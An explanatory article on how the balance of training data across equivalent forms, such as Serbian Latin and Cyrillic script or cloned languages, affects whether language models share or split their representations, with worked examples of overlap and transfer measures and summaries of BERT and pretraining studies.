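# How training-data balance across equivalent forms shapes whether language models unify or split concepts

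## What equivalent forms are and how shared representations are measured

Equivalent forms are two or more ways of writing the same content. Serbian gives a clean example, because its speakers write one language in two alphabets, Latin and Cyrillic. The sentence "Water boils at a hundred degrees" can take either of these shapes:

> Voda ključa na sto stepeni.
>
> Вода кључа на сто степени.

The two lines sound identical when read aloud, but they start out with almost nothing in common for a language model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. Suppose it cuts *Voda* into *Vo* and *da*, numbers 8112 and 1406, and *Вода* into *Во* and *да*, numbers 51930 and 4377. Nothing in these numbers shows that the two words are related. Letters that look alike don't help either, because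 computers store the Latin *o* and the Cyrillic *о* as different characters. Only the full stop is likely to have the same number in both lines.

The token sequences can also differ in length. A tokenizer's vocabulary favours letter sequences that were common in the text used to build it, so the tokenizer tends to split rarer forms into smaller pieces. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 models and counted about 2.0 tokens per word for Serbian in Latin letters, about 2.3 for the same words in Cyrillic, and about 1.2 for English.

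So a model has to learn from its training data that the two lines belong together, and it may not. If it does, it has a unified representation, meaning that it uses the same internal representation of water whichever alphabet the text is in. Otherwise it has a split representation, with one version of the concept tied to *voda* and another tied to *вода*. Some papers call this splitting compartmentalization. A model with a split representation may fail to recall a fact it learned from Cyrillic text when a user asks about it in Latin letters. Aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that developers train for, such as refusing harmful requests and answering honestly, could also fail to carry over between alphabets. Which properties of the training data determine whether a model stores one concept or two?

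### From tokens to features

The model has an embedding for each token in its vocabulary, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Embeddings are normally random at the start of training, so *Vo* is at first no closer to *Во* than to a piece of the word "tax".

The model passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. After each layer, every position in the text has a new vector, its hidden state, which mixes in information from the tokens before it. The hidden state at the end of the example sentence can contain information about boiling water as well as the word *stepeni*.

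Pretraining is the long first phase of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token of ordinary text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that define its computations) to make the right token more probable. For example, after *Voda ključa na sto*, the right token is the start of *stepeni*. This procedure doesn't mark *voda* and *вода* as the same word, so any link between them has to come from patterns in the text.

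The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an SAE feature and often corresponds to a recognisable concept. One feature might be active on text about cooking, and another on sentences about the past. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used dictionaries of 65,536 features to compare the two Serbian alphabets. If a model has a unified representation of water, the same feature should be active on both *voda* and *вода*.

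### Where equivalent forms come from

Digraphia is the use of two scripts for one language. Serbian's two scripts, Cyrillic and Latin, correspond unusually closely. Each has thirty letters, matched one to one, with the Latin pairs *lj*, *nj* and *dž* counting as single letters, so a short program can convert text without changing the wording. A few words are exceptions when converting from Latin to Cyrillic, such as *injekcija* ("injection"), in which the *n* and the *j* are separate letters. Hindi and Urdu correspond less closely because the two standards differ in vocabulary as well as script.

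Transliteration means rewriting text letter by letter in another script, and romanization is transliteration into Latin letters. For example, the Hindi word पानी ("water") becomes *pani*. People who type Hindi this way follow no fixed spelling, and many would write *paani*. One Devanagari word can therefore have several romanized spellings, each with its own tokens.

In code-switching, a writer alternates between languages or forms within one text without translating. For example, *Mujhe yeh report aaj submit karni hai* ("I have to submit this report today") is romanized Hindi with two English words. Researchers also create such text artificially. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced random words in a document with their dictionary translations. If the other language were Serbian, "the cat sat down" could become "the *mačka*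 sat down".

A cloned language is an artificial copy of a language in which every token has a new number and everything else stays the same. To create one, researchers double a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and add $V$ to every token number in the copied text, so with $V = 65{,}536$, token 512 becomes token 66,048. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) defines the clone as a language in which every sequence is exactly as likely as the matching sequence in the original. The two languages therefore have the same grammar, meanings and word frequencies.

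Cloned languages are artificial, but they are useful because they differ only in their token numbers. Real languages differ in many ways at once, so when a model fails to connect English with Arabic, it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. Schäfer and colleagues also treat clones as a rough upper bound on generalisation between real languages, reasoning that a model that cannot generalise between identical languages is unlikely to do so between different ones. They note that the bound applies only to languages with no tokens in common, which excludes pairs such as English and French that share many.

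### Four properties that "balance" can blur

Developers usually call a corpus "balanced" between two scripts when it contains similar amounts of each. But at least four properties of the data can vary more or less independently, and each can affect a model's training.

Equivalent forms differ in whether they share tokens. A token that occurs unchanged in both forms is an anchor. Digits are anchors between the two Serbian scripts, and English *computer* and Portuguese *computador* may share the piece *comp*. The number of anchors alone is a poor measure of overlap, because a few tokens make up most of any text. In the English data of Gaber and colleagues, the most frequent 2% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the running text, so sharing those tokens creates much more overlap than sharing a random 2% of the vocabulary.

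Data share is the fraction of training tokens in a given form. It is the easiest of the four to control, but equal numbers of tokens can contain different amounts of text. At the rates Karne counted for Gemma's tokenizer, a billion tokens of Serbian contain about 500 million words in Latin script but only about 435 million in Cyrillic.

Content balance is how far the forms cover the same topics, facts and labels, regardless of how much of the data each form makes up. The table shows four versions of a hypothetical Serbian corpus of recipes and court rulings. Each cell is a percentage of all tokens.

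| Corpus | Latin recipes | Latin rulings | Cyrillic recipes | Cyrillic rulings | Data share (Latin/Cyrillic) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50/50 | 0 bits |
| B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50/50 | 0.28 bits |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50/50 | 1 bit |
| D | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90/10 | 0 bits |

The last column measures how much knowing the form $F$ helps in guessing the content $C$:

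$$I(F;C) = \sum_{f,c} p(f,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(f,c)}{p(f)\,p(c)}$$

In corpus C, the script fully determines the topic, even though the data shares are equal. In corpus D, the shares are lopsided, but the script carries no information about the topic. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) use this idea of mutual information in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, where they call a language *informative* when knowing it helps a model predict the answer. Content also includes labels, so if every example of refusal in a safety dataset were in English and every example of helpful compliance in Hindi, the form would predict the behaviour.

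The remaining property is contact, which is how often the forms appear in the same document. The most explicit kind is parallel text, which gives the same passage in two forms, usually side by side. Bilingual road signs and textbooks with facing translations are examples. Code-switched text mixes the forms without translating between them. Corpus A could contain a lot of contact, if each web page printed its recipe in both scripts, or none, if the Latin and Cyrillic text always appeared on separate sites.

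Researchers use "parallel" to mean different things. Blum and colleagues call a fact parallel if it appears in the training data in both languages, but in separate examples. Such facts affect content balance without any contact between the languages. Gaber and colleagues machine-translated their English corpus into Arabic, then divided the documents so that none appeared in both languages. The two halves were therefore similar in overall content, but the model was never trained on both a passage and its translation.

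### Measuring overlap inside the model

One way to look for unified representations is to give the model the same sentence in both forms and compare what happens inside it. For SAE features, the usual measure is Jaccard overlap. A researcher runs a sentence through the model, takes the hidden state at the last token of some layer, and lists the features whose activation exceeds a threshold. Call this list the sentence's active set. If two sentences have active sets of $n_1$ and $n_2$ features, and $n_{\text{both}}$ features belong to both sets, the overlap is

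$$J = \frac{n_{\text{both}}}{n_1 + n_2 - n_{\text{both}}}$$

Suppose 40 features are active for the Latin sentence, 40 are active for the Cyrillic one, and 25 are active for both. Together the two sets contain $40 + 40 - 25 = 55$ different features, so the overlap is $25/55$, or about 0.45.

An overlap of 0.45 has to be judged against a baseline, because unrelated sentences also share features, such as those that respond to Serbian in general or to the end of a sentence. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne therefore also compared sentences in Latin script with unrelated ones in Cyrillic, and these pairs averaged about 0.28. An overlap of 0.45 is modest against that baseline, though it would be striking if unrelated pairs averaged 0.05.

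The overlap score also depends on the size of the sets. If one text activates 40 features and the other 20, the score cannot exceed 0.5, even if all 20 are shared. When the sets are small, a single feature can change the score a lot. Two sets of 15 score 0.50 with 10 features in common and 0.58 with 11. Scores are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different dictionaries or thresholds.

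An average over the whole set can also hide poor performance in a feature that matters. Karne's later study of feature labels gives the example of a feature labelled "deception" that works well in English but poorly in Serbian Cyrillic. To measure such failures, Karne used a miss rate, the fraction of feature-sentence pairs in which a feature that should be active is not. If 30 out of 200 such pairs fail in Cyrillic, the miss rate is 15%, however much the full sets overlap.

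Cosine similarity compares two vectors directly, without an SAE. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$, it is $24/25 = 0.96$. Like Jaccard overlap, it needs a control, because a model's vectors may all point in roughly the same direction, which would give even random pairs a high score. For this reason, Schäfer and colleagues compared the embeddings of matching tokens with those of random pairs.

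Researchers also apply cosine similarity to hidden states and gradients. A gradient is the direction in which one training example would push the model's weights. If the gradients for a sentence in two forms point in the same direction, training on either form would change the model in much the same way.

Blum and colleagues built a more specific measure out of cosine similarity, the language unification score. They trained small models on made-up people with invented birthplaces and dates, with several phrasings of each fact in each of two artificial languages. Their score compares similarity across languages with similarity within one:

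$$\text{Unification} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right]$$

Here $X$ is the set of representations of one fact's phrasings in one language, $Y$ is the set for the same fact in the other language, and $\text{sim}$ is the average cosine similarity between members of the two sets, excluding comparisons of a phrasing with itself. Each representation consists of the model's hidden states just before the answer, for example after "Alice Brown was born in". If different phrasings of the fact have an average similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score for that fact is $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$.

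Dividing by the within-language figure builds the control into the measure, but it also gives a model with random weights a score of about 1.0, because such a model distinguishes languages no more than it distinguishes phrasings. A perfect score can thus mean either that the model has unified everything or that it has learned nothing. When choosing between stages of training, Blum and colleagues multiply the score by the model's accuracy within a language. An untrained model with an accuracy of 1% then drops from 1.0 to 0.01, while a trained model with an accuracy of 99% drops only from 0.75 to 0.74.

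### Measuring whether learning transfers

The alternative is to test whether training on one form improves performance in another, without examining the model's internals. Token efficiency (TEff) measures this for language modelling in general. It is based on perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

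Schäfer and colleagues first train models on a single form with varying amounts of data and fit a curve relating tokens to perplexity. They then train a joint model on both forms, measure its perplexity in form A, and read off the curve how many tokens a single-form model would need to do as well. With $t_A$ for the tokens of form A that the joint model received,

$$\text{TEff}_A = \frac{\text{tokens a single-form model would need}}{t_A}$$

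Suppose the joint model receives 120 million tokens of form A and does as well in that form as a single-form model would with 250 million. TEff is $250/120$, about 2.1, so training on the other form has helped. A value below 1 means the joint model does worse in form A than a model trained on the same form A tokens alone. The two forms may be competing for the model's limited capacity or pulling its weights in different directions.

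The highest possible TEff depends on a form's share of the data. With perfect sharing between cloned languages, the joint model would be as good as one trained on the entire corpus in a single form, so the maximum TEff is 1 divided by the form's data share. That is 2 for an even split and 10 for a form with a tenth of the data. If the 120 million tokens above were a tenth of a corpus of 1.2 billion, a TEff of 2.1 would be a real benefit but still far from full unification. The 1,080 million tokens of the common form would have helped as much as about 130 million extra tokens of the rare one, making each common-form token equivalent to roughly 0.12 rare-form tokens.

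Perplexity reflects everything that helps a model predict text, from spelling and grammar to knowledge of the world. To track individual facts, Gaber and colleagues invented 2,048 of them, such as "Neltis is a podcast about the business of coffee", and inserted short texts stating them into the pretraining data, so they would know exactly how often each fact appeared in each language. The target counts were 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures per language, in every combination, so some facts appeared in only one language and others in both. They then tested the model on each fact with multiple-choice questions in both languages.

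A regression then separates the value of the two kinds of exposure. Take a fact that the training data stated $n_A$ times in language A and $n_B$ times in language B. The regression predicts the model's accuracy $y$ on the language-A questions about it with a straight-line formula:

$$y = c + n_A \beta_A + n_B \beta_B$$

Here $c$ is the predicted accuracy for a fact that the model never met. The slope $\beta_A$ is the accuracy gained per exposure in the tested language, and $\beta_B$ the accuracy gained per exposure in the other. The cross-lingual equivalence score is their ratio as a percentage:

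$$\text{CLeq}_{B \to A} = 100 \times \frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}$$

If an exposure in language A adds 0.04 percentage points of accuracy and an exposure in language B adds 0.002, then CLeq is 5%, meaning that twenty exposures in B raise accuracy as much as one in A. A score of 100% would mean that an exposure in either language raises accuracy equally. Gaber and colleagues average the two directions to get a single score per model.

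CLeq is a ratio of two slopes that rise together when a model is better at learning facts, so such a model does not automatically score higher. The estimate is noisy. A plain English–Arabic model scored 0.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.5% to 7.4%, so small negative scores are best read as zero, and gaps of a few points between models mean little. The straight line is also a simplification, since a model learns far more from the first hundred exposures to a fact than from the last hundred.

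Jaccard overlap is the easiest of these measures to compute, because it needs only a published model with an SAE. TEff requires training a series of single-form models for comparison. CLeq requires control over pretraining, so it cannot be computed for a finished commercial model.

### Why the measures can disagree

These numbers sometimes rise and fall together, but they measure different properties. A model can have overlapping activations, transferable learning or shared causes of behaviour without having the other two.

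Measured overlap also depends on the layer. When Schäfer and colleagues trained a model on an even mix of two English clones, matching tokens had almost unrelated embeddings (a cosine similarity of 0.02), but hidden states in a middle layer reached 0.88, so the same model looks split at the input and largely unified a few layers later. Near the output, similarity should fall again even in a well-unified model, because the model has to produce different tokens in the two forms. Despite the 0.88 similarity, this model's TEff was below 1.

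Two forms can also have the same internal structure even when matching words have dissimilar embeddings. Suppose a model gives "dog" the embedding $(1, 0)$ and "cat" $(0.8, 0.6)$, and gives their clones $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The cosine similarity of dog and cat is 0.8 in both copies, but the similarity of each word to its own clone is 0, because the second copy is the first rotated by 90 degrees. Gaber and colleagues found something close to this in their cloned-English models. A single linear transformation recovered much of the correspondence between the copies, but matching tokens were not near each other and CLeq was effectively zero.

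One kind of transfer also does not guarantee another. Gaber and colleagues found that adding Arabic text slightly improved a model's perplexity in English, but almost no facts transferred. Such a model could have a TEff above 1 and a CLeq near zero.

Causal use is harder to establish than overlap or transfer, because a feature can be active in both scripts without the model relying on it in both. Karne makes this point about the Serbian comparisons in *One Language, Two Scripts*. To test whether the model relies on a feature, a researcher can switch it off, or copy its activation from one run of the model into another (activation patching), and check whether the output changes. Suppose a feature for dangerous requests is active on the same request in Latin and Cyrillic Serbian. If switching it off makes the model comply in Latin but still refuse in Cyrillic, then the Cyrillic refusal depends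 on something else, and a developer who adjusts only that feature will change the model's behaviour in only one script.

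## Why separate tokens can keep two identical forms apart

Imagine a corpus of ten sentences. Five are in lower case: "dogs bark" three times and "dogs sleep" twice. The other five are the same sentences in capitals. If the tokenizer gives *dogs* and *DOGS* unrelated numbers, the two halves have no tokens in common. A count of how often each pair of words shares a sentence then looks like this:

| | dogs | bark | sleep | DOGS | BARK | SLEEP |
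|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dogs** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **bark** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **sleep** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **DOGS** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **BARK** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **SLEEP** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The counts form two identical blocks, with zeros everywhere else. A person can match the blocks at a glance, but matching them does not help a model learn word vectors that fit these counts.

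### A rotation that changes nothing

Word-vector methods such as word2vec are older and much simpler than today's language models. They adjust the words' vectors until the dot product of two words reflects how strongly the words go together in text. Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, describe word2vec as implicitly fitting a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

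$$v_i \cdot v_j \approx \text{PMI}_{ij} = \log_2 \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}$$

The cell for *dogs* and *bark* holds 3 of the table's 20 counts, the whole *dogs* row holds 5 and the *bark* column 3. The ratio is therefore $(3/20)/(5/20 \times 3/20) = 4$, and the PMI is 2. It is also 2 for *dogs* and *sleep*. *Bark* and *sleep* never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity, and practical methods settle for some low number, say −5. These vectors fit all three targets:

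$$\text{dogs} = (1, 0) \qquad \text{bark} = (2, 3) \qquad \text{sleep} = (2, -3)$$

The capitals could have the same three vectors. But they could equally well have these, which are the originals turned by 90 degrees:

$$\text{DOGS} = (0, 1) \qquad \text{BARK} = (-3, 2) \qquad \text{SLEEP} = (3, 2)$$

The dot products within the block are still 2, 2 and −5. The same holds for any rotation $R$ in any number of dimensions, because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix:

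$$(Rx) \cdot (Ry) = x^\top R^\top R\, y = x \cdot y$$

So the counts within each block determine the block's shape but not its orientation. The zeros between the blocks add one constraint, that every lower-case word should have a low dot product with every capitalised word. This applies to *dogs* and *DOGS* just as much as to *dogs* and *SLEEP*, so it pushes the blocks apart without showing which words match. If the model has spare dimensions, it can give each block its own set, and each block can still rotate freely within that set.

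Real methods have even more freedom. Word2vec gives each word two vectors, one for its role as the focus word and one for its role as context. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that any invertible transformation of one set of vectors leaves the predicted co-occurrences unchanged if the other set is given a compensating transformation.

Doubling every focus vector and halving every context vector doesn't change the co-occurrences the embeddings predict, so *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* compares embeddings by those predictions and not by their coordinates. Coordinates can also differ between training runs. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) reports that training the same model again generally gives almost the same vectors, up to a rotation or reflection.

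A separate algorithm could still recover the matching from the data by comparing the shapes of the two blocks. A model doesn't learn the matching in ordinary training because it would not improve any prediction.

### How anchors fix the rotation

Now suppose that both halves also contain the digit 2, as in "2 dogs bark" and "2 DOGS BARK". The digit is an anchor, with one vector $a$ that serves both halves. If it is equally common next to *dogs* and *DOGS*, and so on for every other pair, each lower-case vector $x$ and its rotated copy $Rx$ need the same dot product with $a$:

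$$x \cdot a = (Rx) \cdot a \quad \text{for every } x$$

If the vectors $x$ span the space, this is possible only when $Ra = a$, meaning that the rotation leaves the anchor where it is. In three dimensions, the capitals can then rotate only around the anchor's axis, and a second anchor in another direction rules out that rotation too. In $d$ dimensions, $d-1$ anchors in independent directions rule out every rotation, and one more rules out mirror images.

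Joint training on two languages can use this without a dictionary. *Cross-lingual Alignment vs Joint Training* (2019) describes how words common to both corpora act as implicit anchors that keep the languages in one space. *Beyond Offline Mapping* (2020) creates anchors deliberately. It takes words from a bilingual dictionary, replaces their context vectors with the already trained vectors of their translations, and freezes them while the remaining words train around them. *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* (2020) uses the same effect to compare British and American English, where *petrol* and *gas* both appear near stable words such as *cars*.

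### Why shared layers favour sharing

Unlike word2vec, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes both forms with the same layers of weights. Suppose a layer has learned to predict *bark* when the first coordinate of its input is large, which works for *dogs* at $(1, 0)$. That rule doesn't help with *DOGS* at $(0, 1)$, so the model must either learn a second rule for the capitals or move *DOGS* to where the existing rule applies. Rotating one form's vectors can now change the model's predictions, because the layers don't rotate with them.

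A model that is short of capacity should do better with a unified representation, because moving the embeddings together would free weights for other uses. But no individual training example rewards unification. A sentence in capitals only trains the model to predict capitals better, and if *DOGS* starts at a random point, learning a second rule may be the quickest way to do that. Experiments have to establish whether the indirect pressure from limited capacity is strong enough to unify the two forms.

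### Early experiments with BERT

The first experiments used BERT, a 2018 model from Google that learns by filling in missing words. Its multilingual version trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with nothing to mark which passages were translations of each other. Yet after fine-tuning (a short further round of training) on a task in English, it could often do the task in other languages. One popular explanation was that word pieces shared between languages linked them. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) compared it with an English-only BERT, whose success at recognising names in other languages depended directly on shared pieces and fell to nearly zero for languages in other scripts.

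K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested the anchor explanation with an artificial copy of English. They shifted every character's code by a large constant, so that the copy shared no word pieces with English, and trained a BERT on both. They then fine-tuned it in the copy to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 78.0% in the copy and 77.5% in real English, so the skill transferred almost completely. Deeper models also transferred better to Russian. With total parameters roughly constant, the gap between scores in the copy and in Russian shrank from 21.6 points in a one-layer model to 11.3 in a 24-layer one.

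In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) found much the same for real languages. Removing all shared tokens between English and French, Russian or Chinese lowered scores on the same task by an average of only 1.1 points. Giving each language its own copy of the lower six of eight layers lowered scores by 22.6 points and left Chinese at 37.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They also trained separate BERTs on single languages and found that a rotation or reflection could align their representations fairly well, as the word-vector argument suggests. They hypothesized that languages produce similarly shaped representations, and that a model with shared layers saves capacity by making them overlap.

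The hypothesis implies that a model with capacity to spare should share less. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested this with very small BERTs trained on a simplified New Testament and a clone of it. Their score, which averages how often a word or sentence's nearest neighbour in the other copy is its true match, was 0.70 for the basic model. They then removed less obvious links between the copies:

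- the shared vectors that mark each word's position in the sentence;
- the shared special tokens, such as the one that marks a missing word;
- a feature of BERT's training that swaps in random words, which sometimes put a cloned word into an English sentence.

Without all three links, the score fell to 0.12, and to 0.00 in a much larger model. The larger model scored 0.58 with the links in place, so size alone reduced the score only to a limited extent. Reversing the clone's word order reduced the score to 0.01. When the two copies came from different halves of the text instead of the same half, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25.

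These studies showed that a model can align two forms without shared words. But most of the evidence comes from matching representations, or from training a skill in one form and testing it in another. A skill such as judging whether one sentence follows from another may need only rough alignment between the forms, while recalling a fact, such as that a particular company sells silver-plated bicycles, needs a link between particular words.

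### Invented facts in two copies of English

Gaber and colleagues tested that more demanding kind of transfer in models that predict the next token, as current chatbots do. They trained models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters on about 7 billion and 140 billion tokens, always with equal data shares, and added their invented facts at known rates. For two cloned copies of English, the cross-lingual equivalence scores (CLeq), on which 100% means full transfer, were:

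| Model of two cloned Englishes | CLeq |
|---|---|
| Standard training, 360M parameters | −2.6% |
| Standard training, 7B parameters | −1.5% |
| Same documents in both copies | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding tied | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding tied | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding tied | 95.8% |
| Identical initial embeddings | 78.6% |
| Identical initial embeddings and same documents | 84.6% |

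The scores for standard training are all effectively zero, so almost nothing the model learned about an invented company in one copy was available in the other, even though the copies differed only in their token numbers. Using the same ordinary documents for both copies did not help.

The embeddings look like the rotated blocks of the toy corpus. Matching tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.012, but a single linear map fitted on 80% of the tokens raised it to 0.56 on the rest. The two halves of the vocabulary were about as similar in structure as the vocabularies of two separately trained models, so training both copies in one model had done almost nothing to connect their embeddings.

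Tying gives matching tokens the same values in part of their embeddings. At 20% tying, the two copies share the first 192 of 960 values, and the rest can differ. CLeq is still low at that point, but it jumps to 82.7% when half the values are tied. Such a steep rise does not follow from the rotation argument.

Gaber and colleagues also added ordinary anchors by merging some tokens completely. Merging the most frequent 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 66 tokens, had no effect (−1.3%), although those tokens made up 11% of the text. Merging 0.5%, about 330 tokens, gave a CLeq of 43.1%, and merging 2%, about 1,300 tokens, gave 59.9%. This fits the argument about anchors reasonably well, since 66 anchors can fix at most 66 of 960 directions. Frequency also matters, since merging 8% of the vocabulary gave 66.9% when those tokens covered 69% of the text, but 51.7% when they covered 47%. Two scripts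 that share only digits and punctuation may be closer to the 66-token case than to the others.

A shared token also has to mean the same thing in both forms. In another model, both copies used the same vocabulary, but the token numbers were scrambled in the second, so the number for "dog" in one copy might stand for "tax" in the other. Although the copies shared all their tokens, CLeq was again −2.6%.

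### Mapping Arabic onto English tokens

Real languages differ in more than their tokens. The ordinary English–Arabic model scored 0.9%, and an English–Russian one scored 1.9%. To find out how much of this was due to tokens, Gaber and colleagues used a dictionary of 11 million entries to replace each Arabic word with an English equivalent. The text is still Arabic, with the same word order and grammar, but written in English words. For example, the Arabic for "The small boy used a dictionary" becomes "used the boy the small dictionary". When several Arabic words have the same English translation, the method adds a number, as in *dog1*, so that a program can always restore the original.

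The mapping raised CLeq from 0.9% to 12.6% for Arabic and from 1.9% to 23.3% for Russian. The Arabic gain came even though the mapped text took 30% more tokens, so the model saw about 23% fewer Arabic documents. English perplexity also improved slightly, from 19.53 to 18.74. The benefit was uneven. An Arabic exposure was worth 17.9% of an English one for English questions, while an English exposure was worth only 7.3% of an Arabic one for Arabic questions. Gaber and colleagues attribute this difference to the many English words that never appear as a translation of anything in Arabic.

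Two controls support the explanation that shared meanings are what matters. Shuffling the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, lowered the score to 3.0%. Rewriting Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave −0.3%. Romanization puts both languages into one alphabet, but the same letters rarely spell words with the same meaning in both. Romanization might still help with related languages, which have many similar words, or with two scripts of one language, where transliteration turns every word into its exact counterpart.

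Arabic also needed far more sharing than the clone did. Replacing only the Arabic words that have a single-token English match, about a third of the Arabic text, gave 1.6%. Tying half of each embedding gave 1.7% for Arabic and 82.7% for the clone. So separate tokens are enough to keep identical languages apart, but removing them recovers only a small part of what real languages could share.

The size of that part is uncertain because it depends on CLeq's straight-line formula. Gaber and colleagues also tried a curve that levels off, which fitted the data better, but they preferred the straight line because the curve's estimates were less precise. On the curve, word-by-word mapping scores only 0.49%, up from 0.15%, so a thousand Arabic exposures would be worth about five English ones instead of 126. The ranking of the main conditions stays mostly the same, and the straight-line difference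 between mapped and ordinary Arabic is statistically clear (11.7 points, with a 95% interval from 7.5 to 16.1). But the estimate that mapping achieves 12.6% of native learning is much less certain than the finding that it works better than no mapping. Each condition was also trained only once.

### What splitting costs

A split model has to learn the same things several times. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (Howe and Wingate, 2026) measured how much extra training this takes. The study made up to eight clones of English, gave each an equal share of the data, and trained models with about 1 million to 1 billion parameters on about 131 billion tokens. If a model shared nothing between eight clones, it would need eight times as much total training to learn each one as well as it would learn a single form alone.

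The slowdown measure compares how many steps two models take to reach the same loss, the average error in predicting the next token. In a model of 42 million parameters, training on eight forms took 5.0 times as many steps to reach a loss of 4.5 as training on one. By then, each of the eight forms had received only 5/8 as many tokens as the single form had, a token efficiency of 1.6 out of a possible 8. Training on one form therefore helped somewhat with the others, perhaps because the layers learned general skills that any English-like text requires.

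The models with more forms also had a higher final loss, even after very long training. For a 15-million-parameter model, the final loss was 3.93 with one form, 0.15 higher with two and 0.31 higher with four, which correspond to perplexities of roughly 51, 60 and 70. The same was true at every other size tested, including the largest.

Howe and Wingate interpret the lasting gap as competition for capacity. To test this, they replaced the second form's text with random tokens, which contain nothing to learn beyond their frequencies. The model then learned English as efficiently as the single-form model did, but it was less efficient when the second form was Russian or cloned English. Capacity seems to go to whatever has learnable structure, so a form that repeats known content in new tokens can take up more capacity than random tokens do.

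Forms can also compete within one language and one vocabulary. Howe and Wingate invented 15,000 people and presented the same facts about them as short biographies and as questions with answers. A model with 35 million parameters trained only on the biographies completed 83.8% of the facts. When the training data also included the questions and answers, in separate tokens, biography recall fell to 51.5%. When both formats used the same tokens, it fell to 18.8%. Recall in the question format was close to 100% whether the tokens were separate or shared.

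This complicates the case for shared tokens. The two formats shared names and attributes with the same meanings, yet the model did not use one store of facts for both. Howe and Wingate suggest that the questions, the less ambiguous format, took up most of the model's capacity. Separate tokens protected the biographies somewhat, but they also added a second set of embeddings, and that extra capacity could explain part of the difference. Howe and Wingate chose the number of people so that the facts would strain the model, so the result applies most directly to models near the limit of their capacity.

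### Copied embeddings in the two studies

Both studies tested what happens when matching tokens start with identical embeddings but can then move independently. In Howe and Wingate's experiments, models with two or eight forms that started this way learned as efficiently as the single-form model and reached the same final loss. They also took a finished single-form model, copied its embeddings to make two, four or eight forms, and continued training. The loss jumped at first but returned to its old level within 2% of the original number of steps. A unified solution therefore exists and is stable enough to train, but a model that starts from random embeddings doesn't find it.

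Gaber and colleagues got a less complete result, 78.6%, compared with 99.0% for a model with 99.9% of each embedding tied. The difference is larger than the noise from their choice of facts, and they conclude that pretraining drives matching tokens apart. But the tokens drifted only slightly, ending with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The two results are compatible because they come from different measures. Loss is averaged over all text, and both copies contain plenty of ordinary English. CLeq tests facts that may appear in only one copy. If the invented company *Cultramive* occurs only in the first copy, training adjusts the first copy's embeddings for the pieces of that name but not the second copy's. Anything the model stores in those embeddings is unavailable to the other copy. A few thousand rare facts like this hardly affect the average loss. Howe and Wingate also used a lower learning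 rate, which makes each update smaller, but trained for about two hundred times as many steps as the 360M models. Either difference could have changed how far the copies drifted.

When Gaber and colleagues gave their clones identical starting embeddings, transfer rose from none to most of what was possible, with no change to the text. A developer could do something similar for two scripts that match letter by letter, as long as the tokenizer splits words at the same places in both. For English and Arabic, the developer would first need to decide which tokens match.

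### What carries over to larger models

The capacity argument doesn't predict how much flagship models, which are far larger than any of these, will share. A larger model has more capacity to store everything twice, and Dufter and Schütze's larger BERT did share less. But larger models also train on more data, which uses up that capacity, and K and colleagues found that depth helps sharing.

Gaber and colleagues' strongest evidence on scale is that the cloned-English result stayed at zero when the model became about twenty times larger. For English and Arabic, CLeq rose from 0.9% to 5.9% on the straight-line estimate but fell from 0.15% to 0.09% on the curved one, so the trend is unclear. With word-by-word mapping, the straight-line score stayed at 12.5%, so its advantage over ordinary Arabic shrank from 11.7 points to 6.6. Two model sizes are too few to extrapolate from. Perfect clones with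 no contact are also a harsher test than real web data, which contains shared names, quotations and translations. The clone results show that a model may fail to connect two forms when nothing in the data links them, and that more parameters don't necessarily solve this.

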